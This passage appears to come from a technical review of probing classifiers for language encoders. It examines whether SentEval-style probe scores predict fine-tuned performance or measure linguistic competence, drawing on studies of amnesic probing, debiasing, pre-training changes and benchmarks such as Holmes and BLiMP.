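| Moved or replaced words | 79.8 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 91.3 |
| First character | 76.7 | 76.4 | 56.5 | 85.0 |
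| Character codes | 75.2 | 76.1 | 54.0 | 82.7 |
| Random labels | 56.4 | 67.3 | 50.4 | 68.9 |

The probe average identifies the encoder with random labels as a failure, but it is of little use for comparing the other four. The hidden-word and character-code encoders differ by 4.6 points on GLUE but by only 0.3 on the probe average, because the character-code encoder did better on tree depth, top constituents, coordination inversion and the number tasks.

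In Alajrami and Aletras's table, scores on semantic odd man out fall as GLUE scores fall. This suggests that the pre-training task matters for this probing task, although they concluded that it makes little difference to what BERT learns about language. The match could be a coincidence, since it is the closest of nine and was picked after seeing the results, but the pattern recurs in the two smaller models they trained. In the medium-sized model, odd man out ranks all five pre-training tasks in the same order as GLUE. In the smallest, the only reversal is between two encoders whose GLUE averages differ by 0.1 points.

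Bigram shift also separates the two linguistic pre-training tasks from the others, though it greatly favours the encoder trained to find moved words. Performance on both probing tasks also correlated with target-task performance in the intermediate-training study by Pruksachatkun and colleagues. Because both test whether words fit their context, as masked language modelling does, they may measure how well pre-training worked in general more than any particular linguistic property.

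### Encouraging attention to syntax

A more direct test is to strengthen a syntactic property during pre-training and see whether the encoder becomes more useful. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT's attention weights, which set how much each token's vector draws on the vectors of other tokens. BERT normally develops some attention heads that concentrate on syntactically linked words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers added a term to the loss:

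$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting masked words, *D*(*i*) is the set of words that depend on word *i*, and γ(*i*,*j*) is the largest attention weight between words *i* and *j*. A negative λ rewards attention to linked words and a positive λ penalises it. The table shows averages of three runs after 100,000 training steps.

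| Attention to linked words | Hidden-word loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout pre-training lowered both BLiMP and GLUE scores. Rewarding it left the BLiMP score unchanged but cut the GLUE score by 15 points. Someone comparing the encoders by BLiMP alone would therefore have rated the one with the worst GLUE score as equal to the ordinary one.

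The reward also made the encoder much worse at predicting hidden words, and the GLUE scores in the table closely follow pre-training loss, so this result doesn't show that syntactic attention itself harms downstream performance. Chen and colleagues argue that relying on syntactic attention early in training crowds out other useful strategies. Pre-training loss was the better predictor of GLUE scores here, but in *UltraBERT*'s experiments it stopped being a good predictor after about a trillion tokens. Like the probes in several earlier comparisons, loss may be good at identifying badly trained encoders but poor at ranking good ones.

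### Sentence encoders with random weights

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, did not train the sentence encoder. They combined pre-trained word vectors using random weights in three ways. The first uses a random projection to expand each word's vector from 300 numbers to 4,096, then pools the results, ignoring word order. The second uses a random recurrent network to process the words in sequence. The third also processes them in sequence, but uses an echo state network, whose weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades.

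They compared these with InferSent, which was trained on labelled inference data, and SkipThought, which was trained for about a month to generate the sentences before and after a given one. The averages below are calculated from their results on ten transfer tasks and the ten probing tasks. Scores on two of the transfer tasks are correlations, multiplied here by 100.

| Encoder | Transfer average | Probe average |
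|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 79.9 | 63.5 |
| Random projection | 81.8 | 66.6 |
| Random recurrent network | 81.8 | 69.7 |
| Echo state network | 82.7 | 70.6 |
| InferSent | 84.5 | 71.8 |
| SkipThought | 82.4 | 73.4 |

InferSent and the random recurrent network use the same kind of architecture, the same word vectors and equally long sentence vectors, so they differ mainly in training, which added 2.8 points on the transfer tasks and 2.1 on the probes. When Wieting and Kiela chose the best random encoder for each task, InferSent's average lead shrank to 1.7 points, and SkipThought fell 0.4 points behind the random encoders.

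SkipThought had the best probe average but did slightly worse than the echo state network on the transfer tasks, possibly because it used older word vectors. It also had the lowest score on word content, with 79.9% against at least 87.5% for the others. Word content was the probing task that best predicted transfer results in the 2018 comparison by Conneau and colleagues.

A random projection raised the transfer average by almost two points over plain averaging, even though it cannot add information about a sentence. Longer vectors make it easier for a linear classifier to separate the classes. Comparisons of frozen encoders should therefore use vectors of equal length, or at least include a random encoder of the same length as a baseline. These encoders predate BERT and their weights stayed frozen, so the small gains from training are weak evidence of what pre-training contributes to a fine-tuned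 encoder today.

### Adding language-learning tasks

Pre-training can also be changed specifically to improve grammar. Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026), in *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, did this with models that generate text. They turned ordinary text into 14 kinds of exercise, such as correcting typos, restoring shuffled words, putting sentences back in order and filling in a missing passage. They trained models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, either ordinary text alone or text mixed with exercises. In the "separate" setting, the text and the exercises came from different documents. In the "shared" setting, both came from the same 42 billion tokens.

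| Model and setting | BLiMP: text only | BLiMP: with exercises | Average change on 11 general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million, separate | 78.6 | 80.2 | −0.87 |
| 500 million, shared | 78.1 | 80.9 | +0.15 |
| 1 billion, separate | 79.0 | 80.8 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion, shared | 78.9 | 81.2 | −1.38 |

BLiMP scores rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points in all four comparisons. The largest gains, of about 7 to 11 points, were on island effects, the rules about which parts of a sentence a question can be about. The eleven general benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage, changed by an average of −0.07 points. That average includes a five-point gain on COPA, and the other ten fell by about 0.6 points on average. ReCoRD, HellaSwag and LAMBADA fell in all four comparisons, while LogiQA rose in all four but stayed close to chance.

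Results on SuperGLUE were erratic. With exercises, the 1-billion model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell by 7 points in the separate setting and rose by 17 in the shared one. Each configuration had only one training run, so differences of a point or two on any benchmark could be due to chance.

The exercises also replaced ordinary text within a fixed budget, so their benefit may have offset a loss of factual knowledge. To examine this, Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the mixture for the smaller model. Final BLiMP scores were about equally high whether exercises made up 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training data. Compared with the model trained on ordinary text, the model trained on exercises alone scored 23 points lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, and the model trained on 75% exercises scored 4.7 points lower. The two models trained on exercises thus differed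 by about 18 points on science questions despite having nearly the same grammar score.

The experiment evaluated these models on the benchmarks without fine-tuning, so it doesn't test predictions of an encoder's score after fine-tuning. It does show that better grammar scores don't necessarily lead to better results on other tasks.

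## Whether the fine-tuned model uses what the probe finds

A model's grammar scores can improve while its other results stay the same, possibly because the model does not rely on the grammar it has learned. Probe accuracy cannot settle this, because a probe is a separate classifier and does not show what the model does with the information. Researchers have therefore trained models on data where a property could not help, and have erased properties from a trained model's vectors. Both kinds of experiment found properties that a probe can easily read but the model seems not to use. This is a serious problem for explaining a model's performance by its probe scores, but it matters less for forecasting, which needs only a correlation that also holds for new encoders.

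### Readable, needed and used

Suppose an encoder represents each sentence of a film review as two numbers. The first is 1 if the review is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable. The second is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. A sentiment classifier that gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0 is always right. A tense probe with those weights swapped is also always right. The probe can therefore read tense from the vectors even though the sentiment classifier neither needs nor uses it.

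A model can also use a property that the task does not need. If most unfavourable reviews in the training data are in the past tense, a classifier may give tense some weight and then misjudge favourable reviews in the past tense. Models sometimes ignore a property that the task does need. Telling "The dog chased the cat" from "The cat chased the dog" requires word order, but a model that only counts shared words will not use word order even if its vectors contain it.

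A probe tests only whether a property can be read from the encoder's representations. A researcher can test whether a task needs that property by building a version of the task in which the property never varies. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing it inside the model and seeing whether the output changes.

### Training on data where tense cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a version of MNLI, an inference task in GLUE, in which tense cannot help a model tell entailment from contradiction because it is the same in every example. They kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. They made similar datasets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on random MNLI samples of equal size. They then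 ran SentEval's probes for tense, subject number and object number on all the models.

The table gives probe accuracies for a recurrent network with averaged states. Guessing yields 50%.

| Probing task | GloVe word vectors: property varies | GloVe word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: property varies | Random word vectors: property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
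| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant in the training data made almost no difference to probe accuracy. With GloVe vectors, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average across the study's four encoder designs, and it fell in 10 of 12 comparisons. The property's usefulness for the task may therefore have a small effect, but training on less varied sentences could also explain the drop. The filter also probably left in some pairs in other tenses, because its rules for labelling tense agreed with SentEval's labels on 89% of sentences.

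Much of the information the probes found came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When networks trained on all of MNLI started with random vectors instead of GloVe, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, a loss of about two-thirds of the margin over guessing. On the two number tasks, the loss was a little over a third of the margin. A probe on an inference model therefore partly measures information that earlier training put into the word vectors.

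Even with random word vectors, the probes stayed above chance for properties that could not help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues examined this with an artificial task, in which a network classified whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random position in half of the strings, regardless of the correct answer. A probe still detected which strings contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers shortened the vectors, the probe became less accurate, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. Training does not seem to remove useless information when the vector is large enough to hold it, and 768 numbers are more than enough.

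The study tested recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, but no BERT-style encoders. Its conclusion should apply to BERT-style encoders at least as strongly, because they learn to predict hidden words before fine-tuning, and information about tense helps with that.

### A cue that became easier to read as models relied on it less

A probe can even find a cue more easily in a model that relies on it less. Inference models often learn to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) compared ordinary fine-tuned BERT models with models trained to avoid such shortcuts. They tested both kinds on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, and used description length to measure how easily a probe could detect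 the word-overlap cue.

In one set of HANS pairs, the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first. The ordinary model got 6.5% of these pairs right and the best of the other models got 57.6%, so the latter relied much less on the shortcut. Yet the cue was easier to read from its vectors. Using them reduced the number of bits needed to encode the probe's labels by a factor of 4.7, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary model and 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning.

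The researchers report seven correlations between robustness and readability, for different cues and datasets. Six are positive, but each covers only six to eight models and none is significant at the 5% level. The comparison with the ordinary model is better evidence, since nearly all the training methods made the cue more readable on MNLI. This may be because a model has to detect a misleading cue to discount it.

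### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. They removed a property from BERT's final vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. A linear probe reads a property along some direction *w* in the space of vectors. If *w* has length 1, subtracting a vector's component along it gives

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

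and that probe then gets the same value for every word. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so the researchers trained a new one and repeated the step. They stopped when a new probe did at most one point better than always choosing the most common class.

The cleaned vectors then went into BERT's output layer. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

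| Property | Most common class | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity label | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
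| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that probes can find but the model does not use. Probes found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, but removing them did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to what happens after the last layer. When they hid the words, removal lowered performance by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends.

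They also conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance, reporting a rank correlation of "8.5", presumably in hundredths, with a *p*-value of 0.871. The table's figures give a correlation of −0.09 between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.89 to be significant, so the test had little power to detect a relation.

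Raw accuracy is also a poor basis for comparing properties, since always guessing the most common class is right 86% of the time for named entities and 11% for dependency labels. Using each probe's gain over that baseline instead raises the correlation with the loss to 0.77. Part of this may be an artefact, because properties with many classes have low baselines and also lose more directions. The study shows that some readable properties go unused, but it does not settle whether readability and use are related in general.

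### What the removal destroys

Erasing dependency labels meant removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional vector, which leaves little information of any kind. Removing random directions instead did nearly as much damage, so most of the loss is not evidence about the model's use of syntax. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word prediction then recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so removing those labels had also removed other information.

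Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the original method, removing random directions hurt BERT more than removing the targeted ones for two of three properties. They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of the rest. Removing dependency labels this way lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing detailed parts of speech lowered it to 65.4% and removing coarse ones to 86.9%. Removing equally many random directions lowered it by at most 0.3 points.

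LEACE, which provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property, gave smaller losses, but the three properties ranked in the same order. Coarse parts of speech had the highest probe accuracy, 92.4%, and the smallest loss under both methods. The measured importance of a property also depends heavily on the removal method. For dependency labels, the loss was 85 points in the repetition of the original method, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

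Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely partly on features that merely correlate with its property, even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages those other features. Their proof covers the original removal procedure, but using a gentler method does not solve the problem.

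The two-number vectors from the start of this section illustrate this if their numbers can take other values. Suppose the probe's past-tense training sentences were mostly favourable, so the probe learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A favourable review with the vector (1, 2) has a component of 2.2 along that direction, and subtracting it leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The sentiment number has changed sign, so a classifier that uses only sentiment now gets this review wrong. A researcher could mistake the drop in accuracy for evidence that the classifier had used tense.

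Replacing a property's value can work better than deleting it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, changed the grammatical number of the subject in BERT's vectors for sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the task is to choose between "locks" and "lock". They used separately trained probes to score how completely each intervention changed the subject's number and how well it preserved the number of the nearby noun (*keys*). In the last layer, the removal method from amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preservation. A method that uses the same kind of classifiers to swap singular and plural scored 1.00 and 0.72.

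BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. After the swap, accuracy dropped by nearly 100 points with most settings, so the model almost always chose the wrong form. BERT therefore very probably uses the grammatical number that probes can read, at least in its last layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion works badly because every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the altered vectors don't correspond to anything the model has processed.

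Recent work finds the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses in larger models that generate text. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), relations between broader and narrower concepts could be read from all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions found had little effect on the model's word predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for truthfulness. Removing features chosen partly for their level of activity flipped a model's answers 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features that best matched the probe's weights.

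### How fine-tuning changes SentEval scores

These experiments all examine a model as it stands. Forecasting is harder because the suite measures the encoder's vectors before fine-tuning changes them. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) measured that change in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. They ran linear probes for bigram shift, coordination inversion and semantic odd man out on the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, before and after fine-tuning them on several tasks.

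The table shows the change in bigram shift accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12. CoLA is the acceptability task, and SST-2 is the film-review task.

| Encoder | After CoLA: first token | After CoLA: average of tokens | After SST-2: first token | After SST-2: average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
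| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

These results fit the tasks, since swapped words make a sentence unacceptable but rarely change whether a review is favourable. However, the gains after fine-tuning on CoLA mostly disappear when the probe uses the average of all tokens. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on CoLA, the first token's attention in the last three layers also spread over more of the sentence. The encoder may therefore have learned mainly to collect information already present in the other tokens into the first one.

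Probing accuracy falls after fine-tuning on SST-2 whichever way the sentence vector is formed. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the encoder lost the information or a linear probe could no longer recover it. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports that training language models on random labels to make them forget a skill left linear probes about as accurate as before, so the information was still recoverable.

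Fine-tuning on MNLI lowers SentEval scores on more tasks. Mendelson and Belinkov probed BERT on nine of the ten tasks, all except word content, and the average description length rose on all nine, though only slightly for object number and tree depth. After fine-tuning, the labels for bigram shift took about 50% more bits to encode, and those for tense about 28% more.

Changes in probing accuracy during fine-tuning harm a forecast only when they differ in size between encoders, as they did for BERT and RoBERTa. After fine-tuning on SST-2, RoBERTa lost 2.6 points more than BERT on bigram shift, yet it had the better sentiment score, 93.6% against 92.4%. Whether probing accuracy rises or falls also depends on the task, but a suite run before fine-tuning gives an encoder the same scores for every task.

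Fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers. Probes on lower layers therefore describe the fine-tuned encoder more accurately, but this does not make them better at judging what those layers contribute. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) trained probes on BERT's layers to predict the target tasks' labels, and accuracy was near chance for the first six layers. Yet keeping those layers' pre-trained weights and randomising the rest greatly improved fine-tuned accuracy. Early layers can evidently supply something that a probe on them does not detect but that later layers build on during fine-tuning.

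### Equal probe scores and a fourfold difference in results

Two fine-tuned encoders can have almost the same probe scores and very different results. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied encoders that judge whether two scholarly passages have the same authors. All of them started from ModernBERT-base and had the same training data and loss. They differed in the scorer, the function that compares two passages. One scorer averages each passage's token vectors and compares the averages. Another, called late interaction, matches each token $h_i^a$ of one passage with the most similar token $h_j^p$ of the other and adds up the similarities:

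$$s(a,p) = \sum_i \max_j \cos(h_i^a, h_j^p)$$

Recall at 20, the share of correct passages that appear among the first 20 search results, was 0.121 with averaging and 0.485 with late interaction. A variant of late interaction that compares pairs of neighbouring tokens reached 0.497.

The researchers then trained linear probes on every layer to predict features of writing style, such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of common words. The results were nearly identical across encoders. For average word length, the probes explained 57.5% of the variance with the averaging encoder, 58.0% with late interaction and 57.6% with E5, which had not been trained on authorship. A suite run before fine-tuning would have done no better at distinguishing the three authorship encoders, since they all began with the same weights.

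Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching to find out where each encoder forms the information its scorer relies on. They ran the encoder on a passage by different authors, replaced the vectors at one layer with those from a passage by the right authors, then ran the remaining layers and checked whether the model ranked the passages correctly. Patching restored the correct ranking in more than 75% of cases from layer 10 onwards with averaging, but only from layer 15 or 16 with the two kinds of late interaction. They conclude that the difference in results comes from how the scorer reads the vectors rather than from which stylistic features the vectors contain.

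The probe results support this for the features tested, but the evidence is incomplete. The probes read the average of each layer's token vectors, so they could not detect differences between individual tokens, which late interaction uses. The patching results are also hard to interpret. If the researchers had replaced every token's vector at a layer, the remaining layers would have computed exactly what they compute for the right passage, and the ranking would have recovered at every layer. The reported curves must therefore depend on a detail missing from the method's description.

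If the curves are right, training with different scorers also changed the encoders, since the signal forms at different depths. Swapping the scorers after training would be a simple way to separate the scorer's effect from the encoder's. If the encoder trained with averaging did nearly as well as the other when given the late-interaction scorer, the scorer would explain most of the difference. For forecasting, probe scores can therefore at best compare encoders that will have the same output layer and training method.

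### Whether a forecast needs a causal link

Probe accuracy can help forecast fine-tuned performance even if the fine-tuned model doesn't use the property being probed. The regression by Zhu and colleagues requires probe accuracies to correlate with fine-tuned scores, but makes no assumption about why they do. For example, more or better pre-training could improve both an encoder's tense accuracy and its sentiment score. Tense accuracy would then be a useful signal even if no sentiment classifier used tense. Ravichander and colleagues similarly limit their criticism to using probes to find out what a model relies on. They accept that probes can show what information is available to later systems.

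The reply is correct within its limits, and it also makes amnesic probing less relevant. Elazar and colleagues calculated their correlation across six properties within one encoder, whereas a forecast compares many encoders on the same property. Probing accuracy on tense could rank the encoders correctly even if tense mattered less than other properties in every encoder.

If the fine-tuned model doesn't use the property a probe detects, probe accuracy can still correlate with downstream performance, but only as long as whatever causes the correlation persists. The correlation may weaken among encoders that are all well trained, or fail for the first encoder from a new family.

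The formula can also fail when a developer trains for the probe score. Suppose tense accuracy and sentiment scores rise together only because both improve with more pre-training text. Adding tense exercises to pre-training would then raise tense accuracy but not sentiment scores, and the formula would wrongly predict better sentiment scores. The language-learning exercises of Yamaguchi and colleagues had roughly this effect, raising BLiMP scores while general benchmarks stayed about level.

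The fine-tuning method also affects performance in ways that the pre-trained encoder's probe scores can't predict. Mendelson and Belinkov's ordinary and shortcut-avoiding models all started from the same BERT. One got 6.5% of the difficult HANS pairs right and another got 57.6%, but a forecast from that BERT's probe scores would have been the same for both.

A correlation between probe accuracy and task performance is more trustworthy when there is evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the probed property, because improving a property the model relies on should improve its results. But probing for such a property may still not distinguish between encoders. For example, a probe reads grammatical number from BERT's last layer with 99.4% accuracy, so a better encoder could hardly score higher.

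## Whether probe accuracy measures general linguistic competence

The claim that probe scores measure linguistic competence needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that they predict downstream scores. A probe's accuracy shows only how easily one kind of classifier can recover one set of labels from an encoder's vectors, on text similar to the classifier's training data. Inferring competence from this accuracy requires further assumptions, which hold for some probing tasks and fail for others.

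### The argument behind Holmes

Waldis and colleagues make the most ambitious version of the claim that probe accuracy measures linguistic competence, in presenting their 2024 benchmark, Holmes. They argue that ordinary benchmarks for language models (LMs) test several abilities at once. If a model gives a wrong answer to a prompted question about grammar, it may not know the grammar, or it may have failed to follow the instruction. Probing involves no instruction, because the model only has to encode a sentence. They therefore call probing indispensable for "explicitly testing LMs' linguistic competence disentangled from their linguistic performance".

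A search of about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 found 274 that probe language models for linguistic phenomena. These studies used 289 tasks and 161 models, but tested very few of the possible combinations. Researchers ran 72% of the tasks on BERT, but only three models were tested on more than a fifth of the tasks. Part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, was run on 23% of the models.

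Holmes uses the same procedure for 208 datasets and 59 models. It applies a linear probe to each model's last layer and repeats each test with five random seeds. It ranks models by mean winning rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. The datasets cover 66 phenomena of five types. Each of SentEval's ten probing tasks has a counterpart among them, shown in the last column.

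| Type | Datasets | Example of what the probe must decide | SentEval tasks of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Whether "the cucumber were hurled" is correct | None |
| Syntax | 75 | Which part of speech *cucumber* is | Sentence length, tree depth, top constituents, bigram shift, subject number, object number |
| Semantics | 67 | Which role "into the air" plays in the event | Tense, word content, odd man out, coordination inversion |
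| Reasoning | 19 | Whether a sentence contains a negation | None |
| Discourse | 28 | Whether a stretch of text is a main or a supporting part of a passage | None |

Holmes scores are stable across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.02, whereas rewording a prompt shifts prompted scores by about 0.07. Waldis and colleagues also take reassurance from a correlation of 0.65 between a dataset's score and its selectivity. Part of that correlation follows from the definition of selectivity, which is the score minus a control score. Stability shows only that Holmes measures something consistently, which could be competence or something else.

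### Competence, performance and a trained classifier

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. People often produce sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", because the plural noun just before the verb misleads them. They know the rule and would usually correct the slip if someone pointed it out, so the error is one of performance. Linguists cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it largely from people's judgements about sentences, but giving a judgement is itself performance.

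He, Nie and colleagues (2024) treat probing as a measure of linguistic competence in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*. They tested base and chat versions of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on minimal pairs by asking each model which sentence was better, comparing the probabilities it gave the two sentences, and training a logistic regression on its vectors to recognise the correct ones. On syntax, the probe scored 97% and direct questioning 56.1%, close to guessing. They conclude that the models' competence exceeds their performance, and that the probe could serve as "a reliable ground truth for estimating linguistic competence".

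A model can fail a prompted question and still have the information needed to answer it, so a low prompting score doesn't show that the information is missing. But the argument for preferring the probe is circular, because it assumes that the probe measures competence and then treats the other methods' lower scores as underestimates. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same grammatical contrasts it was tested on, while the prompted model got none.

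As a control, He and colleagues gave each sentence a random vector, trained the probe on those vectors, and multiplied the real score by 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the score with random vectors. If *r* were 0.6, a score of 0.97 would shrink to 0.78. But random vectors contain no information about the words in a sentence, so *r* should stay near 0.5 even when a probe could label the sentences from individual words. For example, one BLiMP contrast pairs the acceptable "Most cashiers are disliked" with the unacceptable "Most cashiers are flirted". A classifier could learn which verbs appear in the unacceptable sentences and label new ones by the verb alone, and this control would not reveal it. A classifier trained only on which words occur in each sentence would be a better control.

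There are two further reasons not to treat a trained probe's accuracy as a measure of competence. First, the score depends on the classifier as well as the encoder, whereas competence is a property of the speaker alone. In SentEval's original experiments, a network with random weights reached 89.2% on tense, although such a network does not know English. Second, speakers draw on their competence when they use language, but a probe can detect information that the encoder doesn't use for its task. BERT predicted words just as well after researchers had erased phrase boundaries that a probe could read from its last layer. A probe score is better described as a measure of how available information is to a classifier, which is neither competence nor performance in Chomsky's sense.

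Later papers use "competence" and "performance" inconsistently. Oota and colleagues follow Holmes in describing its short version as a test of linguistic competence. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes Holmes as a test of linguistic performance at the level of internal vectors. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) defines competence as the capacity to generate and comprehend language proficiently, and measures the vocabulary part with a task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Chomsky would have called much of this performance. Two papers that report a model's "linguistic competence" may therefore have measured different things.

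### What ten sentence tasks leave out

A test of general linguistic competence should sample the full range of linguistic phenomena. SentEval's probing tasks cover only two of the five types in the Holmes benchmark, and cover those thinly. The subject number task, for example, requires the probe to tell whether the subject is plural, but not whether the verb agrees with it. An encoder could score perfectly on it without preferring "the dogs bark" to "the dogs barks". The suite has no tasks on negation, pronoun reference, or how one sentence relates to the next, and all its sentences are in English.

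Holmes covers far more, though also only in English. Because it is so broad, some of its datasets test things that a competent speaker could lack. It includes datasets on whether an airplane is bigger than a pen and whether a person of 21 is older than one of 35. Another uses readability scores as labels, calculated with a formula based on the lengths of words and sentences. Its sentiment dataset comes from the same source as SST-2, so film-review sentiment counts as linguistic competence in Holmes and as a downstream task in GLUE.

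Holmes takes much of its grammar from two similar collections, with 67 datasets from BLiMP and 21 from Zorro. Together they make up 42% of the benchmark and all of its morphology. Waldis and colleagues split the minimal pairs into single sentences and trained a probe to accept or reject each one. This loses BLiMP's main advantage, that a model can't pass by learning from labelled examples.

### Syntax or semantics

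Researchers often summarise probing results by saying that an encoder is strong in syntax or weak in semantics. Such summaries depend on how the researchers classify the tasks. The GLUE study by Zhu and colleagues lists tense and subject number as semantic tasks and bigram shift as a syntactic one, but its discussion cites high scores on the first two as examples of rich syntactic information and high scores on bigram shift as an example of rich semantic information. Holmes classifies tense as semantic and subject number as syntactic. It also counts sentence length as syntax, although SentEval classifies it as a surface property.

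The choice of which probing tasks count as syntax can reverse a conclusion about which encoder captures it better. A 2021 experiment compared encoders trained on natural and on shuffled sentences. The encoder trained on natural text leads by almost ten points on average if the syntax tasks are tree depth and bigram shift, but the one trained on shuffled text leads by two if they are tree depth and tense.

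A probe that correctly labels the tense of a main verb may be relying on the verb's form or its meaning, so the task's name doesn't show which one the score reflects. This matters for the claim that probe accuracy measures linguistic competence, because that claim relies on the names to interpret the scores. It doesn't affect a regression, which uses only the scores.

### Word counts and invented categories

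A probing task measures knowledge of structure only if simpler cues don't solve it. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, tested this in seven languages with the task of telling yes/no questions from content questions, such as "who" or "when" questions. They compared probes on Glot500-m, a multilingual encoder, with classifiers that received only weighted counts of each question's word pieces. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two counting classifiers and of the probe at its best layer.

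| Language | Word-piece counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4 | 85.7 |
| English | 83.6 | 97.3 |
| Finnish | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 80.9 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 82.6 |
| Korean | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 97.3 |

The count-based baseline beat the probe only in Arabic, where many yes/no questions contain a particle, *hal*, that marks them as such. The probe did better in the other six languages, so the encoder's vectors made some information available that the counts did not. Its 2.8-point lead in Korean is too small to rely on, however. The published percentages suggest test sets of roughly 80 to 110 questions per language, so that lead is about three questions.

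The 85.7% score in Arabic is 12 points below what a classifier achieves from word-piece counts alone. It is therefore weak evidence that the encoder knows how Arabic forms questions, or that it knows more about questions in Arabic than in Korean, where it scores 76.4%. The same reasoning applies to SentEval's tense task, where knowing only which words occur is enough for 77.7%.

Kokot and Poelman also predicted measures of sentence complexity, such as tree depth. On four of seven measures, the counting methods had higher selectivity than the probes. That comparison is less informative, because the paper reports each method's result for the language in which it did best. For tree depth, it compares word counts in English with the probe in Korean.

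A probe can also succeed on a category that does not exist. *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025) used 100 examples of each of five sentence constructions. The examples of each construction were all of the same kind, but prompts could lead a model to produce false distinctions among them. The study then tested for these false constructions in the model's implicit knowledge and found that probing experiments would have confirmed them. A probe's success at separating two groups of sentences is therefore weak evidence that the distinction is part of anyone's grammar. Tense is a credible category because linguists have established it independently of any probe.

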